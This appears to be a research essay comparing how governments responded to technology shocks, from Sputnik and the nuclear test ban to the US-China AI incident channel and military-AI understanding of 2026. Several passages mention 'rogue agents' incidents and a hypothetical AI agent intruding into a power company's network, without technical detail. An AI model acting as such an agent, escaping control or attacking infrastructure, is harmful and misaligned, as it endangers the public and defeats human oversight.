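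The governments announced the result on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical. Each describes a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and China's State Council said "in November 2026".

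The texts also use different names for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said the two sides had agreed to use his term. The Chinese text still calls it AI, as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The difference has had no practical effect so far, but it is a small reason not to rely on one government's account of what both have agreed.

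ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on improving communication between their armed forces in a crisis. It also reports that analysts considered the new working groups useful even though the summit had produced no major breakthrough. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, thought the two governments were trying to make stable relations depend less on the two leaders.

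On 28 September Guo said that China was willing to continue its dialogue with the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Chinese officials had taken the same position at the Geneva talks in 2024.

### What an incident channel needs

In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel but did not say publicly when they would use it. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes reported that by 17 November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning.

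The negotiators apparently left the details for November because they had run out of time. That explanation comes from *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The article cites people close to the Chinese negotiators. It lists questions for the next meeting, including how to grade risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if a government fails to report. It also calls for other countries to have a say.

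The threshold for reporting matters because a government will draw conclusions from silence as well as from warnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American officials discover a Chinese AI agent inside a power company's network and think there is a 40 per cent chance that China sent it deliberately. They expect China to report 80 per cent of real accidents, and to falsely report an accident after 20 per cent of deliberate attacks. They should then put the chance of an attack at about 14 per cent if China reports an accident and about 73 per cent if it doesn't.

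Suppose instead that Chinese officials have a higher threshold and report only 40 per cent of accidents. The probability of an attack after silence would then be about 47 per cent, but American officials who did not know about the higher threshold would still put it at 73 per cent. Without an agreed threshold, the channel could make an accident look more like an attack. EconoTimes cites a similar warning by Christopher LaRoche in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and could mistake a technical event for an attack.

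The Cold War hotline did not need such a threshold, because leaders could use it for any message they thought urgent. The AI channel could work the same way and still be useful in an emergency. But Bessent expects each side to notify the other promptly of serious incidents, which is closer to a duty to report. A government would also have to learn of the incident first, perhaps from a company with reasons to keep it quiet.

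### Shenzhen and the November dialogue

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Bessent had said in a speech nine days earlier that the meeting would "advance" the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and keep them under human control. China's public summary of the September agreement had mentioned neither subject.

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the understanding from the interview: people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The first version would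 cover a drone choosing a single target, but the other two might not.

The understanding is wider than the one Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is less well documented than the Lima statement, which appeared in both governments' summaries. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi wanted the two countries to cooperate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account, but it does not mention armed forces or an agreement on them. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

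Even a clear text would not settle what counts as human involvement. A commander might approve every strike, or approve a general plan and let software choose the targets. Neither government could easily check which the other was doing, and either could add or remove a human approval step by changing its software.

It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* reports that on 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman declined to give a date and told the reporter to ask the responsible department. The governments had still not announced a date by 17 November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks after the trip mentioned a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin's column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as planned for that month,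 and argued that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

Officials may have met quietly, or the leaders may have counted their own conversation as the exchange. Either way, the two governments have not published a reporting threshold, a list of contacts or any other sign that the channel is ready to use.

### Talks and tighter controls

The United States continued to restrict China's access to technology throughout these talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. China had proposed export controls on some of its own AI technology in October.

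The new American rules came four months after Kimi K3, but the model may not have caused them. Congress had been pressing for similar limits before its release, and a scandal at Nvidia had recently drawn attention to chip sales. Bessent did connect the wider policy to Chinese AI, saying that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

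Bessent also saw no conflict between this competition and the military understanding. He is right that a government can try to build better models than its rival while both keep people in charge of their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to the moon while agreeing to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. But competition can make people quicker to trust software with military decisions, especially if they think they will lose a battle by waiting for a human to approve an action.

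None of the 2026 agreements limits what either country may build or provides for inspections or penalties. According to EconoTimes, Brookings Institution fellow Kyle Chan said that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, but warned that distrust between the governments could slow progress.

Bessent has argued that China is willing to talk because the United States is ahead. The order of events in the spring partly supports him. Mythos showed a large American lead, a Chinese institution asked for access, and within six weeks China had confirmed a dialogue. But the United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Chinese delegation in Geneva mostly complained about chip controls. And China agreed to the incident channel in September, two months after Kimi K3 had made the American lead look smaller.

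The opposite theory, held by some Chinese observers, is that Washington seeks talks when its lead is small. The September agreement fits this theory better, but the May agreement does not fit it, because American officials wanted talks just after Mythos had shown how far ahead they were. A shared danger explains both dates more simply than either theory. Bessent's explanation is also convenient for his government, because it makes tighter controls look like a way to help the talks.

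### Scoring the three shocks

| Shock | What it mainly revealed | Negotiation | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, April | A danger to both countries, and an American capability | Level 1: agreement in May to hold talks, first exchange in September | Unclear: the June order restricted foreign users generally |
| Kimi K3, July | A Chinese capability | None about the model itself | Probably: tighter chip controls in November |
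| Rogue agents, from July | A danger to both countries | Level 2: incident channel agreed in September | None clearly caused by the incidents |

The results are provisional because the two-year window runs until 2028. The November understanding would also reach level 2 if China confirmed it, but so far the main evidence for it is Bessent's account.

The pattern fits the idea that shared dangers favour negotiation and a rival's capabilities favour racing. The same governments threatened sanctions over one shock and arranged talks over the other two. But the September agreement came after all three shocks and carried out a plan the leaders had made in May, before Kimi K3 and most of the agent incidents. The incidents probably explain why the governments wanted an incident channel, but they do not explain why the governments were talking in the first place.

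Uncertainty about how Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 added to suspicion of China, but uncertainty about whether an AI incident was an accident or an attack gave both sides a reason to want a way to communicate. Reagan's uncertainty about Soviet fears had similarly given him a reason to offer reassurance in 1984.

Some politicians and companies benefited from alarm about China, and the chip controls suited several of them. Others promoted alarm about runaway agents, and there were public calls for regulation for weeks before the September summit. The channel let Trump respond to those calls without imposing new rules on American companies, which may be one reason he accepted it.

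The governments also had a model for the channel in the hotline of 1963, and experts had proposed a similar one for AI before September. The leaders were therefore able to announce the plan after a few days of talks, but it did not specify when anyone should send a message.

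## Ready proposals and expert networks

The ideas for the 1963 hotline and the 2026 AI incident channel were both circulating before alarming events made leaders willing to take them up. A shock can create an opportunity to negotiate, but how governments use that opportunity depends partly on which proposals already exist.

### Problems, policies and politics

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave this idea its standard form in a 1984 book about policymaking in Washington. In *Multiple streams analysis*, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that he described three separate "streams". In the problem stream, officials notice some problems, often because of a sudden event, and ignore many others. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions. In the politics stream, elections, public moods and interest groups affect whether leaders want to act. Major change becomes possible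 when the streams meet during a "window of opportunity", but most windows close before anyone uses them.

Attention can shift in days, but a workable policy usually takes much longer to develop. Specialists circulate and revise drafts until the plan looks feasible, affordable and acceptable to politicians. Its supporters then wait for a problem they can attach it to. Kingdon also thought that officials may keep attending to a problem only when they know a solution exists. If so, having a plan ready can influence whether officials treat a shock as a problem to solve.

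The same reasoning applies to racing. DARPA had a draft programme before Congress became alarmed about Japan, and the US Army had a rocket in reserve when Sputnik went up. Armed services and research agencies have staff who write such plans all the time, while few officials are assigned to prepare agreements with a rival. After a shock, a plan for racing is therefore more likely to be ready than a plan for cooperation.

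An agreement between two governments also requires both to be willing at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that each government would accept a certain treaty in one year out of five. If their willingness varies independently, both would accept it in only one year out of 25. A shock that frightens both at once makes them more likely to be willing together, so a ready proposal may be much more useful after a shared danger.

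### Who prepares the plans

*Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening essay of a collection on expert influence, defines an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, standards for judging evidence, beliefs about what causes a problem, and practical work on solving it. They do not have to be scientists or come from the same discipline.

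Haas expects leaders to turn to these networks when they cannot foresee the consequences of their choices. Experts then help them decide what their country's interests are, and some take posts in ministries or international bodies, where their influence can last. The experts supply knowledge of physical and social processes, not guesses about a rival's intentions. A seismologist could tell Kennedy how well instruments detected explosions, but not whether Khrushchev planned to cheat. Expert networks should therefore be more useful after a shock that reveals a shared danger than after one that reveals a rival's capability.

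*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) applies this approach to nuclear arms control. Around 1960, American strategists at universities and at RAND argued that enemies could make each other safer without becoming friends or disarming. If each side's missiles could survive an attack, neither would gain by striking first. A good missile defence could therefore be dangerous, because it might encourage a first strike, as Soviet-bloc officials later feared SDI would. Several of these strategists worked for or advised the Kennedy administration.

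Soviet leaders at first found this argument strange. In 1967 their premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that defensive weapons saved lives and that the two countries should limit offensive ones. Over the next five years, American and Soviet scientists discussed missile defence at private meetings, and diplomats negotiated for more than two years. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

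Adler concludes that the American network was key to creating a shared international understanding of arms control. The change in the Soviet position supports him, but Soviet leaders also had reason to fear that the United States would build the better defence. Adler adds that the network was several factions with common opponents, so experts may not need to agree on everything to have influence.

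### The test ban before Cuba

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It released about 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 of the boat's crew developed radiation sickness, and one died that September. A month after the explosion, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

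Castle Bravo revealed a danger to people everywhere, but no talks devoted to a test ban began within two years. Governments discussed testing only as part of general disarmament, and nobody had worked out how to verify a ban. This is evidence against the view that a shared danger is enough to make governments negotiate, and it is consistent with the view that they also need a ready proposal. The fallout also fell mainly on people outside the two superpowers, which may have made it easier for both to continue testing.

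The explosion helped bring scientists together. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others warned in a public manifesto that nuclear war could end the human race. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, three of them from the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the danger. This was the first of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs regularly talked in private.

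Sputnik started a race, but it also indirectly gave Americans who favoured negotiating a nuclear test ban better access to the president. Eisenhower had relied heavily on weapons scientists who wanted to continue testing. After the launch he brought James Killian and a new advisory committee into the White House. Jacobson and Stein, in their study of the test-ban talks, call this change "a new base for scientists". The committee was more open to a ban than the weapons scientists were.

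In July and August 1958, experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to decide whether they could detect secret nuclear tests. They agreed on a system of about 170 stations on land and ten on ships. It would pick up underground explosions as small as five kilotons, although inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty and suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. By early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing.

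The experts' agreement soon began to break down. In January 1959 American officials presented data from their latest underground tests, which had produced weaker signals than expected, so more explosions would be hard to tell from earthquakes. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, also calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge, deep cavern could muffle its signal by a factor of up to 300, so in theory a 300-kiloton explosion might look like a one-kiloton one. Digging such a cavern would have been extremely difficult, but opponents of a ban now had a technical argument that its supporters could not quickly answer. Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans were going back on their word.

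The moratorium was informal and lasted only as long as all three governments wanted it. France, which was not part of it, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. The Geneva scientists had shown that experts from rival countries could write a joint report, but their report did not keep their governments from testing.

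On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties in Geneva. One banned all tests and required inspections but left their number open. The other banned all but underground tests and required no inspectors. The Soviet Union rejected both. When Khrushchev accepted a limited ban the following summer, the second draft already contained most of what negotiators needed for a treaty.

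In Kingdon's terms, Castle Bravo drew attention to the problem, scientists and diplomats worked on the policy for years, and the politics changed only after the Cuban crisis and the Soviet split with China. The experts probably helped most by establishing which tests each country could detect from outside the other's territory, since the 1963 treaty banned those tests and still allowed underground ones.

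### The seismometers of 1986

Khrushchev had refused more than three inspections a year. In 1986 Gorbachev's government let American scientists install instruments near its main nuclear test site.

The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing on 6 August 1985, but Reagan declined to join the moratorium. Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, was already promoting joint monitoring stations around both countries' test sites. That October, at a conference in Copenhagen, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov told his American colleague Frank von Hippel that foreigners could place seismometers around the site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Cochran calls this an "astonishing reversal" of Soviet secrecy.

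The environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences ran the project without waiting for an agreement between their governments. According to AC4, a Columbia University research centre that interviewed Cochran, the project was meant to show that seismometers could verify a ban on all but small tests. In September 1987 the scientists set off three large chemical explosions in the region. Because they knew the size and location of each explosion, they could measure how well the stations detected it.

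The project weakened the old claim that Moscow would never allow such monitoring, but it did not produce a ban, and the United States continued testing until 1992. The project is therefore better evidence that scientists can prepare ways to verify a ban than that they can persuade a government to use them.

Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, makes the broadest case for the scientists' influence. He follows their contacts with Soviet officials from Khrushchev's time to the early post-Soviet years and concludes that these efforts mattered for arms control. Many observers think such influence was negligible and credit Reagan with ending the Cold War. Abrams (2001), in a review of the book, dismisses the emphasis on Reagan's hard line as "conservative mythology", but he had helped to found a physicians' movement whose work the book examines.

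Much of the other evidence also comes from people who took part. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, in Physics Today, is by participants who hope to encourage other scientists to do similar work. Soviet records could provide a check on these accounts, but Matthew Evangelista had found less in the archives than he might have hoped, according to *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, a set of interview notes from Russian Peace and Democracy.

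### What was ready for AI in 2026

American and Chinese experts had been discussing AI for years before Claude Mythos. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The two institutions published three reports on terminology. Officials must agree on what "incident" means before they can report one to each other.

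The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading scientists from China and the West since 2023. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, the scientists called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies, including a system for reporting incidents. Washington and Beijing announced their channel two years later.

The most detailed plans came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. After the May 2026 summit, Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, proposed a voluntary channel for urgent technical information. Civilian agencies would run it, with the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on the American side and perhaps the foreign ministry and internet regulator on the Chinese side. Three tiers would determine when and how to use it. The channel would cover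 malfunctions, stolen models and misuse by criminals, but not deliberate attacks by either state.

Elmgren and Koh based the plan partly on the failures of older hotlines. Calls on the hotline between Beijing and Washington went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided in 2001. A separate defence line requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Elmgren and Koh therefore recommended routine messages between emergencies, so that officials would know the line worked and whom they were talking to.

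Before the September agreement, Godek and Elmgren's IAPS report, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposed regular meetings and joint reviews after incidents, modelled on an existing arrangement for talks between the two countries' armed forces about safety at sea. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* addressed the thresholds for alerting other countries. On 3 September, Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) suggested starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. It also advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology controls just before a dialogue.

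| Proposal | Who made it | What the governments had announced by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for AI incidents | Elmgren and Koh; Xiao | Agreed in September |
| Keeping export controls out of the talks | MacCarthy and Schonander | Left out of the American proposal in September |
| Extending human control beyond nuclear weapons | Xiao and colleagues | An understanding on military decisions, by Bessent's account |
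| Tiers or thresholds for using the channel | Elmgren and Koh; Gomez and Machado | None |
| Named agencies to run it | Elmgren and Koh | None |
| No new restrictions just before talks | Xiao | The United States tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting |

The detail about export controls comes from *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the day after Bessent made the proposal. Overall, the governments adopted the general ideas and left out most of the specific ones.

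### Can anyone show influence?

The dates count against a large role for IAPS. OECD's *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026) collects news reports from 7 May that both governments were already considering official talks on AI crises. The IAPS plan appeared only after the leaders had agreed to a dialogue. It could still have influenced the September proposal through IAPS researchers' contacts, though those contacts do not show that it did. Elmgren, for example, had written *Ahead of Beijing*, an article about the risk of losing control of AI, with two former American security officials, Steven Kelly and Mark Beall.

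The content of the agreement also does not settle whether officials used the IAPS plan. They would probably have announced a general incident channel with or without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance they used the plan starts at 50 per cent, and that the probability of announcing such a channel is 90 per cent if they used it and 80 per cent if they did not. The announcement then raises the chance that they used the plan only to 53 per cent. An unusual detail that they would adopt with a probability of 30 per cent if they used the plan, and 3 per cent if they did not, would raise it to 91 per cent. The short texts of September contain no such detail.

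IAPS has since published a memo recommending a standard written form for reporting serious incidents. The case for influence will be much stronger if the governments adopt a similar form or officials release drafts that cite the plan.

AI experts are also less united than the network Haas described. *Architecture Without an Architect?* observes that separate communities discuss military, civilian and advanced AI, and finds no consensus on what to do. Xiao, however, thinks the main obstacles to official cooperation are political, since unofficial groups already discuss many of the technical questions.

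### Willing leaders and forgotten failures

Leaders may listen to experts only when they already want an agreement. Von Hippel (2013) recalls that when he and other Americans met Velikhov in the early 1980s, they did not know he belonged to Gorbachev's circle of advisers. Gorbachev and his liberal advisers already wanted to end the arms race. The scientists who arranged the monitoring were therefore helping a willing leader, and their American counterparts had much less success with Reagan. Likewise, the limited test ban made no progress until Khrushchev wanted it.

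Leaders who want an agreement still need something to agree on. Asia Society warned in June 2026 that without agencies able to test models and set thresholds, support from leaders would produce "a channel rather than a process". The agreement reached that September is consistent with this warning. Experts probably have more influence over the terms of an agreement than over whether governments want one. Haas similarly accepted that the international distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow experts' preferences.

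Research on expert networks also favours those that succeeded, because scholars have more reason to study a network that helped produce a treaty than one that only published papers. Cross (2013) notes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most of the research consists of single case studies, often of scientists.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes how the physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep fission research secret before the atomic bomb existed, with limited or ambiguous results. Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control of atomic energy before anyone had tested a bomb, and after the war American officials presented a detailed version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. Bohr's appeal and the Baruch Plan both failed, even though the plan followed one of the greatest technology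 shocks in history.

Nobody knows how many other plans officials never read, so the successes cannot show how much a ready proposal improves the chances of agreement. Researchers could find out with the AI plans of 2026, because they can list them now, before anyone knows which ones governments will use.

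## Comparing the cases

The table scores each shock on the four features, on racing, and on the highest level of negotiation reached within two years. A "yes" in the third, fourth or fifth column marks a feature that should push governments towards racing. The scores for 2026 are provisional.

| Shock | What it revealed | Ambiguous intelligence | Alarm paid at home | No proposal ready | Racing | Negotiation | Time taken |
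|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, October 1957 | Capability | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | – |
| Missile gap, from November 1957 | Capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Level 1 | About a year |
| Space race, from Starfish Prime, July 1962 | Mainly shared danger | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Level 2 | 15 months |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | Capability, then shared danger | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Level 3 | Under 10 months |
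| Fifth Generation, October 1981 | Capability | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | – |
| War scare, autumn 1983 | Both | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Level 2 | 8 months |
| Memory-chip slump, 1985 | Capability | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Level 3 | About 15 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Both | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Level 2 | 11 months |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Mainly shared danger | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Level 1 | 5 months |
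| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | None so far | – |
| Rogue agents, from July 2026 | Shared danger | Yes | Partly | No | None clear | Level 2 | About 2 months |

Governments raced after eight of the eleven shocks, and probably after Kimi K3 too. With so few exceptions, the table cannot show much about what causes racing. Some of the racing also had little to do with the shock in its row, since the moon programme began before Starfish Prime and the chip controls began before ChatGPT.

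Negotiation varied much more than racing did, and it usually happened alongside racing. The four features are therefore more useful for explaining when governments also negotiate with a rival than when they race.

### Which features matter

Of the factors compared, the kind of shock best matches the outcomes. Four of the five pure capability shocks led to talks at most. The exception is the chip slump, after which the United States used trade penalties to get binding limits from an ally. All six shocks that revealed at least some shared danger led to talks, and five of them led to a channel, a joint statement or a treaty. But the chip case shows that states can reach an agreement without a shared danger, and the Castle Bravo test of 1954 suggests that a shared danger does not always produce one, since no talks devoted to a test ban followed within two years.

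Ambiguous intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for racing. The United States raced after the chip slump, when the market figures were clear, and ambiguity about AI accidents in 2026 helped lead to an incident channel. What governments were unsure about seems to matter more. They never got beyond talks when they were unsure how strong the rival was, as with Sputnik, the missile gap, the Fifth Generation and Kimi K3, but they reached level 2 when they were unsure whether the rival was frightened or whether an incident was an accident. This distinction comes from these same cases, so it needs testing on others.

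Somebody gained from alarm in every row of the table, so this third feature cannot explain why some shocks led to agreements and others did not. It could still be necessary for racing, but we would need a case in which nobody gained to find out. Alarm helped those who already wanted something, which in 1985 was protection from imports.

A cooperative proposal was ready in four rows, and all four reached level 2 or higher. Of the rows without one, only the chip dispute did. The table cannot separate the effect of this fourth feature from that of shared danger, because the same four rows also score well on shared danger. No row combines a pure capability shock with a ready proposal, or a shared danger with no proposal at all.

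### Three cases outside the set

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years before the date the CIA had thought most likely. An American aircraft collected debris from the test, so officials in Washington knew about it within weeks. They knew much less about whether Soviet scientists were also working on a hydrogen bomb.

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, several physicists, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and influential members of Congress pressed for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb first. In October the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against it. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to pledge not to develop the weapon, and thought that existing instruments could probably detect a test. On 31 January 1950,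 President Truman ordered the work to continue.

This case fits the pattern. The shock revealed a capability, the important intelligence was ambiguous, alarm helped people who wanted a new weapon, and the pledge was an idea two scientists wrote down after the shock. A more developed plan might not have changed the result, because Soviet physicists were already studying hydrogen bombs in 1948.

The Baruch Plan is a better test of whether a plan can work without a shared sense of danger. In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States proposed that an international authority control uranium and hold a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was in place, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Officials wrote the plan in the spring of 1946, so by the strict rule used here it was not ready in August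 1945, but it was far more detailed than anything available after Sputnik.

The two governments discussed the plan at the United Nations but reached no agreement. EastWest Institute's *Controlling Cyber Conflict* attributes the Soviet refusal to fear of being locked into technological inferiority, while The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* emphasises the plan's provisions for verification. Both are plausible, since the Soviet Union was behind and had secrets to protect. Hatz reports other explanations, including worries about sovereignty and political manoeuvring in the United States. Hiroshima had mainly shown Soviet leaders what a rival could do. They had begun their own crash programme that same month, and the plan, though detailed, did little to change their position.

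Chernobyl involved both a shared danger and a proposal for managing it. A reactor exploded there on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government did not admit it publicly until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected fallout. By early June, Gorbachev was suggesting an "international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy" (Nye 1987, *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*).

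On 26 September, five months after the accident, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions. One requires governments to notify others quickly of an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border, and the other provides for emergency help. The drafters could start from guidelines the agency had issued on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The conventions are binding, but they set no limits on reactors, so they count as level 2. Governments did not agree on a treaty on reactor safety until 1994.

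Together with Castle Bravo, these cases partly separate the effects of a shared danger from those of a workable plan. Castle Bravo exposed a shared danger, but there was no workable plan for dealing with it. The Baruch Plan offered a plan when there was no shared danger that both sides put first. Neither led to an agreement within two years. Chernobyl had both features, and agreement came quickly. The chip dispute ended in a bargain with neither, so the combination isn't necessary, but it has the best record in these cases.

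### Verification

Governments may reach agreements when compliance is easy to check, whatever kind of shock they have had. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, make the most careful case for this. They ask why rivals rarely agree to arm less when doing so could usually save them money. A state could ease fears of cheating by opening its territory to inspectors, but they argue that the inspectors may also learn how to attack the bases they visit.

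A deal therefore requires monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but not so revealing that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. When no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the two sides don't reach a deal.

Invented numbers can illustrate the first requirement, leaving out the discounting of future payoffs in their model. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 1 a year and has a 10 per cent chance each year of producing a weapon worth 60 to the cheat. A year of cheating is then worth 6 − 1, or 5. Suppose also that the agreement saves the two sides 10 in total, and that the cheat loses all of it if the weapon works, because everyone then finds out, or if the other side detects the unfinished programme. If the chance of detection is q, the expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9q), which equals the gain from cheating when q is about 44 per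 cent. If the weapon were worth 90, the gain would be 8 and q would have to be about 78 per cent.

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory by looking at what officials believed about monitoring in three cases: Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. The arms races in these cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

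Between the wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They failed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and only inspectors could have monitored those factories. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow him.

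The Cold War evidence includes two pairs of negotiations. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made fixed launchers easy to count. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting medium-range missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept such visits to its own factories. Later in the decade it proposed access to a single Soviet factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without showing the details of permitted ones, and the INF Treaty followed.

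These comparisons persuasively explain which weapons governments agree to limit. They also fit the test ban, and even the ban on orbiting bombs, since poor monitoring is tolerable when there is little to gain by cheating. The theory is less useful for explaining when agreements happen. A hotline needed no verification, yet Washington and Moscow did not set one up until after the Cuban missile crisis. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal before its enforcement matters. A shock may help make them open to one.

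### Parity, new leaders and cheap limits

Governments may also be more willing to agree when neither is far ahead. The Baruch Plan's failure fits this explanation, and Hatz cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the superpowers accepted the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other. But the United States was well ahead in missiles when it signed the test ban, and in AI when it agreed to talks in May 2026. Parity probably matters most for agreements that would freeze one side's lead, and hardly at all for a hotline. War on the Rocks lists the need to preserve parity among the assumptions about arms control that should be reconsidered.

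A change of leader helps to explain the INF Treaty. *The Gorbachev Revolution* (Snyder 1988) describes Gorbachev's acceptance of the zero option as a substantial concession. The change of leader also makes Coe and Vaynman's second pair of negotiations harder to interpret. They report that Soviet political leaders came to think their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. A different leader might have kept believing the generals, so it is hard to separate the effect of the new leader from that of the smaller risk from inspections. A change of leader explains other cases poorly. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both in office before and after the Cuban crisis, and Trump and Xi led their countries through all three shocks of 2026.

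Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* offers a broader version, based on about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. She argues that political upheaval in a rival state makes other governments less sure of what that state wants. For example, a government that is 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat signs nothing. If upheaval lowers that figure towards 50 per cent, an agreement becomes worth the risk, provided that monitoring is strict. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate, while Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal.

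Vaynman's argument gives some independent support to the distinction between two kinds of ambiguity. Doubt about a rival's intentions can make an agreement more attractive to a government that had expected the worst. A government that had trusted its rival informally would respond differently, and Vaynman expects it to ask for a written agreement with light monitoring.

The best rival explanation is that governments agreed to measures that required them to give up little. Hotlines and joint statements do not restrict weapons. The test ban still allowed underground testing, the 1963 resolution covered bombs that neither side had put in orbit, and Japanese chipmakers made money from the price floors. The Chernobyl conventions mostly require governments to share information. No agreement reached within two years forced either side to give up a major weapon. The INF Treaty did, but it came four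 years after the war scare.

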